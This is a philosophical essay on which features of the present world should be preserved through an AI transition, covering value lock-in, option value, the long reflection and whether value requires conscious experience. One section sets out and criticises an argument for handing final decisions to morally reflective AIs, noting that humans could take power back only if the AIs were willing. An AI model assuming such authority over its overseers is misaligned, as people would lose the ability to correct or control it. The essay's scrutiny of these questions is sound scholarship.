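# Which features of the present are worth preserving for future decision-makers

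## Why decide what to keep before knowing what is valuable?

Many people who study the long-run future expect a period of rapid change, perhaps when AI comes to outperform people, after which the direction of history may be hard to alter. We call this period the transition, and we call whoever is in charge afterwards the future decision-makers, whether they are people, institutions, AI systems or a mixture. Those who make the large choices during the transition will not know what is ultimately valuable, and they could lose things that nobody could bring back later, such as a species or a way of life. They therefore have to decide which features of the present to keep before they know what those features are worth.

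Suppose a coalition of governments comes out of the transition without rivals. It can write a constitution for the whole world and leave enforcement to an AI system that will still be running in a million years. The delegates mean well but disagree. Some want as much happiness as possible, whether in brains or in computers. Others want human families, faiths and languages to go on much as they are. A smaller group thinks preventing suffering matters most and would leave most of space empty. If the delegates vote now, the winners' mistakes will last as long as the constitution does. If they instead write down only what everyone accepts, the document will be short and may leave out something that nobody thought to mention because it had always been there.

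In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such enforcement could work. The founders train an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of upholding it. They put the police and armed forces, by then largely machines, under its authority and store copies of it in several places. As the enforcing AI systems learn and change, someone reloads the original to check that their goals have not changed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

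### From blind forces to deliberate steering

No earlier generation has had power of this kind. *The Choice Transition* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, 2024) describes the history of the world as a succession of forces. Physics gave rise to life, and evolution gave rise to human minds and, with them, culture, but none of these forces was directed at producing the next. Even culture developed without foresight for most of its history. People made cheese, for example, long before anyone knew about bacteria. Humans can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on small and medium scales, such as planning a building or a vaccination campaign. On the largest scale, they mostly get results that nobody chose. Factory farming is one of the essay's examples. People like to eat meat, markets add up their preferences, and the result is a system that many find repugnant.

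A Choice Transition, in Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's sense, happens when deliberate steering becomes strong enough to control which new forces emerge, and so to keep its own position. This requires a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition that can see far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces, cares a good deal about long-term consequences, and can coordinate on doing what it thinks good. The world today falls far short on all three, though AI could help with foresight, and AI negotiators could settle bargains that people never find the time for. Automation might also make coordination easier by concentrating power in a small group. A democracy with well-informed voters would also qualify.

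Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's best guess is that such a shift is very likely at some point. They think it could fail if AI-run firms, free of the scruples of human owners and employees, competed so hard that nobody could pursue anything except efficiency and growth. One reader, Elias Schmied, argued that because nearly all the earlier forces were forms of Darwinian competition, permanent steering would have to control competition along every dimension, even within the steering body's own decisions. This is a serious difficulty for permanent steering, but it matters less for deciding what to keep, because a coalition that steered for a few centuries and then lost control could still have destroyed things beyond recovery.

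### Lewis and the conditioners

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian author, who foresaw and dreaded something like this. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature always amounts to the power of some people over others, including people not yet born. If one age ever gained "the power to make its descendants what it pleases", everyone born later would be subject to that age.

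Lewis granted that parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but he said they mostly failed and were themselves bound by the morality they taught. He called this shared morality the Tao and found it in Egyptian, Hindu, Confucian, Norse and Christian texts. He used the name "conditioners" for the people who would finally have a technique that worked. They could produce any conscience they liked, so they would need a reason to choose one over another. They could not appeal to duty, since they would be deciding whether to keep the sense of duty, or to an idea of the good, since they would be choosing among such ideas. They could only follow their strongest impulse, which would come from heredity, digestion and the weather. The final conquest of nature would therefore leave all later people subject to nature, through the impulses of a few.

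Lewis's argument establishes less than he wanted, because it needs conditioners who have stepped outside every value at once. The delegates in the example can question one value while relying on the rest. Lewis allowed for this when he wrote that a moral tradition can develop from within, as a language does when a poet who loves it changes it. A narrower version of his worry remains, and it does not require the Tao to be the only source of value. A generation that alters the faculties by which people tell good from bad cannot afterwards use the old faculties to check whether the change was an improvement. Even someone who thinks traditional morality largely mistaken has a reason to be careful about making such a change.

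### Lock-in and moral uncertainty

Writers on the subject now discuss Lewis's fear under the heading of lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become so stable that later correction is unlikely. MacAskill points out that a central case is rulers who could change course but never will, although the word suggests that change is impossible. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their account, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but will very probably hold values from a much smaller set afterwards. This definition allows for continued change. Whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power might settle a great deal about the long run, even if the winner's form of government kept changing.

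MacAskill argues that values and institutions could become permanent even though almost nothing in history has lasted. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins and then stops. Rulers so far have died, failed to fix the values of their heirs, and left behind institutions that drifted away from their aims. Technology could remove each of those limits. With an AI trained to imitate him closely, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Values could also become fixed without a dictatorship. Some moral progress may come from new generations who grow up without their elders' views, and it could end if people choose the values of the children and AI systems they create. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments with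 no end date.

Perhaps value lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hold that it essentially requires a Choice Transition, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give some reason for doubt in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They modelled how norms evolve in a population that uses AI frequently, and they warn of value lock-in where the AI's alignment does not adapt as norms change. Mathematics and simulation can show that this is possible under stated assumptions, but not how likely it is in a real society. Estimates of the overall danger are personal judgments. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover, but says he is not confident that the events he has in mind will happen.

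Lock-in is a worry because we do not know what is good. Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view is right, rather than being unsure about facts. The delegates could agree on every fact about brains and computers and still disagree about whether to fill the sky with happy machines. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill notes that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill infers that the present generation probably makes mistakes as serious. People who doubt that there is an objective moral truth can share this worry. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that they can replace "the correct view" with "the preferences I would have after ideal reflection". Those preferences may differ from today's just as much.

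### Choosing an end, mending faults, or buying time

The delegates could write the best society they can imagine into the constitution. In *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls this utopianism and notes that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards have tended to look dystopian to later readers. Earlier utopians at least had no way to make their plans permanent.

Or they could give up on grand aims and deal with the most urgent problem, then the next. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. It works well when people can see whether a repair has helped and can undo it if it has not. MacAskill objects that many huge problems arrive at once in the transition, and the method gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and coordination. The method is also weak here because its reformers respond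 to complaints, and people seldom complain about losing something they never noticed they had.

MacAskill would rather aim for a good intermediate state. The earliest version of this idea was the long reflection, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted. In Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reduces the risk of catastrophe and keeps it low, then takes its time to work out what it wants, and only then sets about achieving it. Ord spoke of the reflection taking centuries or more. MacAskill has suggested ten thousand years and even a million, which is short compared with the billions of years that might follow. In his version, AI systems would contribute arguments while people kept the final judgement, at least at first.

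Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objected that ordinary life is full of irreversible change. Small local choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to shifts that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than protection against asteroids or pandemics requires. People raised under it would come to see endless discussion as normal, and if ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, which the pause relies on. These objections to a general halt seem right. Ord hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules would prevent catastrophe,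 but such rules would not stop the slow, uncoordinated drift that Hanson describes. Hanson's argument has less force against the more modest project of keeping a few particular things through a period of change.

MacAskill has since moved to a more general idea, viatopia. This is an intermediate state in which a society is "on track for a near-best future" even though nobody in it may yet know what that future would be, much as adventurers lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground without knowing where they should end up. A long reflection is one form viatopia could take, and it might be short if superintelligent AI did much of the thinking. In a footnote to the forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome,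 meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. "On track" is therefore a weaker standard than it sounds, since a society with an even chance of that outcome and an even chance of something worthless would just qualify.

To say what such a society would contain, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's societal primary goods are the equivalent for a whole society:

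- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the means to profit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

He also wants conditions that help a society choose its direction. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. Decision procedures should help people realise what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

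David Mathers, commenting on the forum version, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The analogy of the lost adventurers is a partial answer, since they can recognise high ground without knowing the way home. Wei Dai's objection is harder to meet. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society that tries to let the better arguments win brings its disagreement about values into the procedure for settling it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such proposals, finds that they tend to describe the state to reach but leave out the dangerous period before it. Proposals like MacAskill's also assume that institutions can keep options open without creating a lock-in of their own.

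### Keeping beliefs and keeping features

A society could have all five societal primary goods even if nobody in it felt anything. Rawls could assume that there would be people living recognisably human lives to enjoy their health and freedom. In a transition where designers choose what kinds of mind exist, they also have to decide whether there will be such people. So anyone aiming for a good intermediate state still has to ask which parts of the present it should contain.

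It matters a good deal whether a generation preserves what it believes to be good or features that may be valuable whatever it believes. Suppose Aristotle's Athens had possessed the coalition's AI. If the Athenians had used it to enforce what their best thinkers held to be good, Athens would still have slaves now. If they had used it to make sure that there would still be creatures who can suffer, people disturbed by cruelty, and cities with customs unlike their own, they might have kept much of what later people needed to see that slavery was wrong, even if they never suspected it themselves.

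The distinction between preserving moral reactions and preserving beliefs is not sharp. Somebody has to pick the features to keep, and will pick them by present-day standards. People's moral reactions are also beliefs of a sort. In practice, though, future decision-makers have to obey a belief that the founders wrote into an enforced constitution, while they can examine and overrule a moral reaction that survives as a capacity or as a record.

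Six features make a reasonable working list. No single author proposed this list, and it may be incomplete. Beauty and wild nature are obvious candidates to add.

- Conscious experience is there being something it is like to be someone, which may be absent in even a very capable machine.
- Sentient life means the beings, and the kinds of being, that now have experiences which feel good or bad.
- Moral intuitions are judgements that something is right, wrong, good or bad which do not rest on conscious inference, like the recoil from cruelty to a child.
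- Consistency is the fit among a person's or a society's values, so that acting on one does not mean betraying another.
- Slack is freedom from pressure strong enough to force every resource into survival or competition.
- Diversity covers the differences among people, cultures and species, and perhaps in future among kinds of mind.

Each of these features might bear on value in more than one way. At a restaurant dinner, the pleasure of eating is a constituent, because it is part of what makes the evening good. The oven is an enabler, a feature that helps to produce, protect or discover what is good, though it is not good in itself. The queue at the door is an indicator, because it is evidence that the food is good but does not make it so. A feature in any of these roles tracks value if it varies with how much value there is.

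Features with different roles need different treatment. A diner loses nothing when the owner replaces a gas oven with an electric one that cooks as well, and nobody needs the oven once the last dish is out. Paying people to stand in the queue does not improve the cooking, and it makes the queue useless as evidence. Without the pleasure, the evening is worse even if the oven and the queue are unchanged. A feature can also have two roles at once. Good company is part of a good evening, and friends will also tell the cook when the sauce has gone wrong.

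Conscious experience seems most like a constituent of value, slack like an enabler and moral intuitions like an indicator, though philosophers dispute all three classifications. If moral intuitions are only an indicator, someone who treats them as a constituent may preserve them perfectly in minds so altered that the intuitions no longer respond to anything good or bad.

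## When is it worth paying to keep something of uncertain value?

The delegates could not afford to keep everything that might matter. Suppose they are considering a region where people would grow up without AI advisers. They think there is a 10% chance that people raised there will be better judges of some moral matters than anyone else, which would make the region worth 100 units. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Scholars will need a generation to find out, and running the region costs 6 units until then and 9 afterwards. If the delegates close it, nobody can start it again, because no adult will remember how to bring up children that way.

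A delegate who compares only keeping the region forever with closing it now will vote to close it, since keeping it costs 15 and has an expected benefit of 10. But the delegates could also keep it for a generation, at a cost of 6, and then reconsider. In one case out of ten, they would learn that the region is worth 100 and pay 9 more to keep it. In the other nine, they would close it and save the 9.

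| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for ever | 0.1 × 100 − (6 + 9) | −5 |
| Close now | 0 | 0 |
| Keep for review | −6 + 0.1 × (100 − 9) | 3.1 |

So the region is worth keeping for now, even though the delegates think it is probably worthless. The 3.1 is option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when one may learn more before deciding. This holds even if the delegates are not cautious, because they are only comparing averages.

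### Irreversibility, waiting and news

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the expected net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. One of their examples is a redwood forest that its owner can log or leave standing. Logging is practically irreversible, so even if it looks profitable on average, the owner will generally do better to wait if there is a good chance of soon wanting the trees back.

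Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same point about business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), a forerunner of that book, gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 to build and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets now sell for $100, and next year the price will settle at $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. The firm should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of seeing the price first, and the firm should build at once.

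Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set the two models side by side and argued that they are formally equivalent. Both compare choosing after the news has come in with choosing beforehand on the basis of averages:

option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

Here a and b are the uncertain payoffs of the two later choices, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The result is never negative, because someone who knows more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. For the region, a is the payoff of continuing after a generation (91 or −9) and b is the payoff of closing (0), so the formula gives 9.1 − 1 = 8.1. This is the delegates' average saving from avoiding the upkeep of 9 in nine cases out of ten. Keeping the region for ever was 5 worse than closing it, and subtracting this from 8.1 leaves the gain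 of 3.1. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* prefers to reserve the term for this smaller figure, the gain over the best choice available to someone who had to commit today.

Option value exists only when a loss can't be reversed, the decision can wait, and new information could change it. If the delegates could reopen the region later for less than 60, and records alone could show whether it had been worth having, they would do better to close it now. If a neighbouring power is about to seize the land, there will be nothing left to review. If the scholars learn nothing, the delegates will face the same odds a generation later with 6 already spent. Carrying on will then look worth 10 − 9 = 1, so they will do so and end up at −5, just as if they had committed at the start.

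The economist Ben Bernanke showed that only the possibility of bad news can justify postponing an investment that looks good today. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to start a graduate degree in philosophy. Registration closes in two weeks, and in one week the government may cut the salaries of tenured philosophers by 20%. If the degree looks worthwhile now but would not after the cut, the student should wait. A rumour of a pay rise would be no reason to wait, since the student means to enrol anyway. Westeren applies this to conservation by treating letting something go as the investment, so the bad news would be that the thing was valuable after all.

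Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's case, the information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. In a transition, much of the information may depend on the decision. If nobody is raised without AI advisers, nobody can find out whether such people judge better, so closing the region also destroys the evidence about whether it mattered. That strengthens the case for keeping it. But people can learn some things only by making changes. For example, a society that kept everything as it was would never learn what it is like to live with redesigned emotions.

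It is unclear how much option value matters in practice, because few researchers have measured it. The OECD reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value people placed on waiting a year to learn more was over three quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the climate if we wait too long to cut them. Similarly, delaying a transition to advanced AI could mean that people die of diseases AI could have cured, which is as irreversible as losing a way of life.

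Someone also has to make sure that the review happens. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, either after a fixed period such as 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. These are good models for commitments that people might come to regret. Protection for an irreplaceable feature should instead continue unless people decide to end it, because if it lapses by default, one inattentive generation can lose the feature by accident.

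### What later people might find out

Westeren describes three ways in which something that looks unimportant now could prove valuable. People may find a use for it, as they would if the sap of an obscure tree turned out to be ideal for batteries. They may come to want it because their tastes differ from ours. Or they may discover that it was valuable all along and that we were wrong about it. All three could apply to an odd cliff formation that will fall into the sea unless someone pays a great deal to save it. Nobody cares much about it now except the local children who like playing on it, but it might contain a rare mineral, appeal to later tastes, or have a value that people today fail to see.

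Economists have long counted possible new uses, but Westeren argues that they undercount the other sources of option value, partly because they have focused on species and neglected landscapes and ways of life, and partly because they treat value as the satisfaction of preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a problem with this view of value, which Westeren illustrates with zebras. Suppose that future people want zebras to exist, and that today's governments secretly hide them all underground. Later generations believe that zebras are extinct, so although their preference is satisfied, it does them no good. Or suppose that future people would have loved the look of the cliffs but get a perfect copy instead. If natural things deserve a kind of respect that copies do not, something is still missing. Someone who thinks that only preferences matter will not accept this last case,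 and Westeren does not insist on it. But a person would have to reject every one of these sources to conclude that losing the cliffs would mean losing no option value.

For most of the six features, the third source is the most important. The delegates worry that they may be wrong about what matters, as Aristotle was about slavery, not that they will miss an industrial use for moral intuitions.

The third source is also the hardest to quantify. The owner of a redwood forest can look up the price of timber, but there are no statistics on how often something that everyone dismissed turns out to have great moral value. The delegates do not need an exact probability, though. Keeping the region for review is worthwhile if the chance that it is valuable exceeds 6/91, or about 6.6%, while keeping it forever is worthwhile only above 15%. But the value of 100 is also a guess, and someone free to imagine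 a large enough value can justify keeping anything. Westeren accepts two limits on this. Money spent on saving one thing is not available to save another, and there is strong reason not to preserve things that are harmful now, whatever their option value.

### Do people just get used to the loss?

If the delegates close the region, people born later will find other things to care about. They may be as satisfied as they would have been with the region, and then it is hard to say what they have lost. The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined people who had learned to enjoy plastic trees and electronic birdsong, and he could not help believing that something horrible would have happened to them.

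Westeren first replies that people do not always adapt. Under repressive regimes, some people usually go on valuing what the regime has banned, often suffering greatly for it. They may do so because they hope to get it back, which nobody can hope for with an extinct species. Westeren answers that if adaptation made up for every loss, losing an enormous amount to climate change might not be bad in terms of preference satisfaction. Since that is absurd, either something besides preferences matters, or people today may to some extent let their own values guide what they leave behind.

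The second reply is better than the first. Most dissidents remember what the regime took away, or had parents who did, which would not be true of people born a century after a transition. Westeren also expects future people to go on having different tastes and ideals, because we are unlikely to become "a species of clones". That assumption is safe for climate policy, but much less safe if people can choose the values of their children and of the AI systems they build. Westeren objects to deliberately shaping what later people want because it fails to respect their autonomy and because expecting it to work would be hubristic. With good enough technology it might work, which would leave only the first objection.

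Something may therefore be lost even if people adapt, and adaptation may be why nobody notices. If the delegates' successors have all grown up with AI advisers, they will probably ask those advisers whether the region is worth its cost. Scholars who bring good news about the region may then find that nobody in power can see why the news is good.

### Will anyone act on the news?

The calculation so far assumes that future decision-makers will recognise the region's value, if it has any, and act on it. Suppose they do so only with probability q, and otherwise close the region. Keeping it for review is then worth −6 + 0.1 × q × 91 = 9.1q − 6. This is positive only if q exceeds about 0.66, so delegates who trust their successors to get it right two times out of three would barely break even.

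Successors might also make the opposite mistake and keep a worthless region. If they do so with probability r, the delegates must subtract 0.9 × 9 × r, or 8.1r. Even if q were 1, r would have to exceed 0.38 to eliminate the gain.

But q may be lowest in the futures where the most is at stake. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the argument that humanity should survive for now, even if we are unsure whether the future will be good, because later generations can always choose extinction if things go badly. The post replies that the inhabitants of a truly terrible future would probably be unable or unwilling to do so, since otherwise their world would hardly be so terrible. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents. It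 also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between them could make it hard to coordinate on any moral priority.

This objection applies only in part, because ending a civilisation takes extraordinary self-denial, whereas keeping a small region takes only a line in a budget. But the possibility of bad futures still lowers the average. Suppose there is a 70% chance that thoughtful people will be in charge, who would make the right choice nine times out of ten, and a 30% chance that whoever is in charge will not care. Then q is 0.63, which is too low to justify keeping the region.

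Delegates who distrust their successors may want to bind them. Suppose the chance that a feature is valuable were 30% instead of 10%. Keeping it for ever would be worth 30 − 15 = 15, and keeping it for review would be worth 27.3q − 6, which is more only if q exceeds about 0.77. If q is lower, the delegates do better to make the protection permanent and accept a little lock-in. This works for a constituent of value, such as the happiness of animals in a reserve, which is good whether or not anyone in power appreciates it. It does not work for the region, because even if its people are good moral judges, making it permanent achieves nothing when nobody consults them.

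The delegates could try to raise q instead. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 would turn an expected loss of 0.54 on the region into an expected gain of 2.19, and better decision-makers would also make better choices about every other feature.

### Who should decide?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues against relying on people to make the decisions. He thinks that AIs could become much wiser and more virtuous than any human, so giving humans a veto would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also thinks that a transition will demand decisions faster than people can make them, and that people are bad at acting on moral conclusions. Those who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and if a superintelligent AI announced that the suffering of wild animals was a grave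 moral problem, most people would probably ignore it. The errors that people still make are disproportionately the ones they least want to correct, so many would persist if AIs only gave advice.

The handoff to AIs that Bentham's Bulldog wants could be gradual. Digital minds might receive political rights and slowly come to outnumber everyone else. If there are objective moral truths, the AIs would act on them. If not, they would act on a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection, with each view weighted like a party in a parliament. The handoff should happen only if people have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge, and willing to revise their values, but only for good reasons. They should be immensely more intelligent than people before they take over most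 decisions. They should first show that they can handle smaller matters, such as running a company, and then go through a period in which people make the large decisions in consultation with them.

One obvious objection to handing power to AIs is that nearly all humans would lose their say in the largest decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more of them. This reply assumes that digital minds will have interests, and it doesn't address who would make them. If a government could create voters who held the opinions it liked, elections would exist in name only. Another reply is that people could keep control of the solar system and leave the rest of space to the AIs, which would probably satisfy many people who care mainly about life on Earth. Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that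 voting matters only because of the decisions it leads to. The objectors disagree because they regard self-government as part of what makes a society good. For them, a handoff protects other features of the present by giving up one they wanted to keep.

The objection from domination applies even if everyone has a vote and the AIs rule well. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a liberal view on which nobody has the right to impose values on others, however wise they are, and people must always be free to leave. Bentham's Bulldog says that if a hands-off policy were best, morally reflective AIs would know it and adopt one. A liberal will answer that such freedom lasts only as long as the AIs approve of it. But the liberal view has a similar problem, because a right to leave needs an enforcer strong enough to overrule anyone, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction.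 Somebody will hold final authority in either case, so the objection is mainly a reason to limit that authority and does not by itself favour humans over AIs.

Misalignment is the most serious of the three. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should hand power to AIs with alien goals, and expects people to learn fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved the problem. But the AIs must stay aligned while remaining open to changing their values, and each condition makes the other harder to meet. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that we should distrust our moral beliefs because of how they evolved, and should therefore drastically revise human values. They suggest that if such arguments could turn an AI against its original aims, the AI would probably be vulnerable to other alignment failures too.

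Suppose an AI with a good record says that human ideas of fairness are an illusion. It may have discovered something true, or its reasoning may have gone wrong. Bentham's Bulldog would first establish that the AI is good at philosophy, then ask it which of these had happened. But philosophers have no agreed answers to the hard questions, so they can test the AI only on easier ones, and good results on those are weaker evidence the further the AI's claims are from what people already believe. Nobody can therefore be confident that an AI's q is high in the cases where its advice would be most surprising.

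Handing power to AIs is also an irreversible investment. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, its benefits should outweigh the value of being able to do it later with better evidence. Bentham's Bulldog correctly points out that people in power can also do permanent damage, so waiting is risky too. The essay's suggestion that humans could take power back through a legal procedure such as a constitutional convention is less convincing, because they could recover it from far more capable AIs only if the AIs were willing. The general handoff should wait until the evidence on alignment is much better.

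Choices about what to destroy can follow a different rule in the meantime. Wrongly keeping the region after the review loses 9, while wrongly closing it loses 91, so it makes sense to require the consent of both people and AIs before closing it. Suppose that people would recognise its value with probability 0.5 and AIs with probability 0.6. Neither probability is high enough alone to justify keeping the region for review. If their mistakes are independent, though, the chance that at least one of them would save a valuable region is 0.8, and keeping it for review is worth 1.28. That falls to about 0.5 if each would also insist on keeping a worthless region one time in twenty. The comparison with Carlsen is weaker here because this veto covers only irreversible decisions. Bentham's Bulldog proposes something similar among AIs, in which governments would require the leading models of several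 companies to agree on a plan before it goes ahead. Both arrangements are worth less if the parties make the same mistakes, which may well happen because the AIs learned from human writing, and from much the same writing as one another.

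## Can anything have value without conscious experience?

Suppose the delegates who want as much happiness as possible win the vote and fill a thousand solar systems with machines designed to feel joy. If the machines feel nothing, the delegates have probably wasted those solar systems, and they won't learn this from talking to the machines, which sound like happy people.

Anyone who calls the thousand solar systems a waste is relying on one of two claims. One is the experience requirement, that nothing is good or bad in itself unless it involves someone's conscious experience. The other is the experience-only view, that nothing is good or bad in itself except how experiences feel from the inside. The experience-only view implies the requirement, but many people accept only the requirement. They may think that friendship is worthless among beings who feel nothing, and also that it is bad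 to have a friend who secretly despises you, even if you never find out. An argument against the experience-only view may therefore not refute the requirement, which is enough to imply that the solar systems are a waste.

### A world that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, defended the view that value requires consciousness in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Leaving aside the qualities of people themselves, he could find nothing that seemed good on reflection without some relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He applied this even to beauty, and thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He said that when people call beauty objective, they mean only that the same standard is valid for all minds.

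In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that he considered it rational to produce beauty even if nobody could ever experience it. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, and that anyone who could affect which of them existed, and could do nothing better, would have a duty to choose it. Anyone who agrees must reject the view that only conscious experience, or things that someone experiences, can have value.

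Readers cannot follow Moore's instructions without picturing the two worlds, which makes them observers of worlds that are supposed to have none. They find the filth disgusting because they are imagining it. If Moore had said only that two lifeless planets differ in the arrangement of their minerals, few readers would mind which one existed. Later in the same book, he conceded that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. So even if he was right about the two worlds, a future full of beautiful things but without observers would be a very poor one.

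The best-known modern illustration of the idea that value requires conscious experience is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but in which no being is conscious or has any welfare that matters, and called it "a Disneyland with no children". His earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), explored how unguided competition could lead to a similar outcome by producing ever more complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating the kinds of being that people care about. If feeling uses any resources, and machines without it work just as well, competition will favour those machines.

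Bostrom's example does not show that value requires consciousness. The society he describes lacks welfare as well as consciousness, so someone who thinks unconscious machines could have welfare will agree that this society is worthless but deny that every unconscious society would be.

### Wanting without feeling

That person has some support from standard theories of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the one living it. Of these, only hedonism mentions feelings, since it counts only pleasure and pain. Desire theorists say a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want, and objective-list theorists point to things like knowledge, achievement and friendship. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini combine these other two theories with leading accounts of what it takes to have a mind. On many of those accounts, a system has beliefs and desires if its internal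 states play the right part in guiding what it does. Some AI systems already store goals, make plans and act on them. If they have desires, and if satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, then things can go well or badly for these systems whether or not they feel anything.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that welfare requires consciousness even on these theories, and that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini fail to show otherwise. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks it is better off when it succeeds. The disagreement is over what more a system needs to have welfare. Veit would say it needs feeling, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would say it needs real beliefs and desires.

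Desire theorists can point out that people often get what they want without noticing. If a woman wants her estranged brother to recover from an illness, and he does, a desire theorist will say that this is good for her even if she never hears of it. But she is a conscious person who cares about her brother and would be glad to know. It is much less clear that his recovery would benefit her if she could never have been glad about anything. The view also has a practical problem, because if satisfied desires are enough, the delegates could produce enormous value by building trillions of simple programs that want the sun to go on shining, which most people would regard as cheating.

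Other philosophers reject the requirement without relying on desire theories of welfare. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. People might therefore owe such a being some respect for its choices, even though they could not make it happier. Neil Levy points out that one can reasonably doubt whether insects and their relatives are conscious, but that there is less reason to doubt that they have some other mental states. He thinks those states can explain much of why these animals matter.

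Even people who think value requires consciousness disagree about which kind it requires. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* contrasts the philosopher Peter Singer's view that moral standing depends on experiences that feel good or bad with David Chalmers's view that consciousness of any kind is enough. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who see, think and have aims but feel no pleasure or pain, and he believes it would be wrong to kill one for convenience. If he is right, the delegates should look for more than the capacity for pleasure and pain when they ask whether a machine has moral standing.

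The claim that agency matters even without feeling is harder to dismiss than Moore's claim that beauty has value even if no one sees it. But most examples that make the claim about agency attractive involve beings who feel, so it is hard to be sure that their feelings don't influence our judgment. It remains more likely than not that value requires conscious experience.

### The experience machine

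Sidgwick also held the experience-only view, and thought pleasure was the only thing worth having for its own sake. He admitted that people sometimes prefer knowledge or freedom to happiness, but he thought that in "a cool hour" they could justify this only by the happiness that knowledge and freedom bring. He also argued that common sense praises such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, as when people respect a science more once it has proved useful. But people would also respect a useful science more if knowledge were good in itself, because its uses would add to its value.

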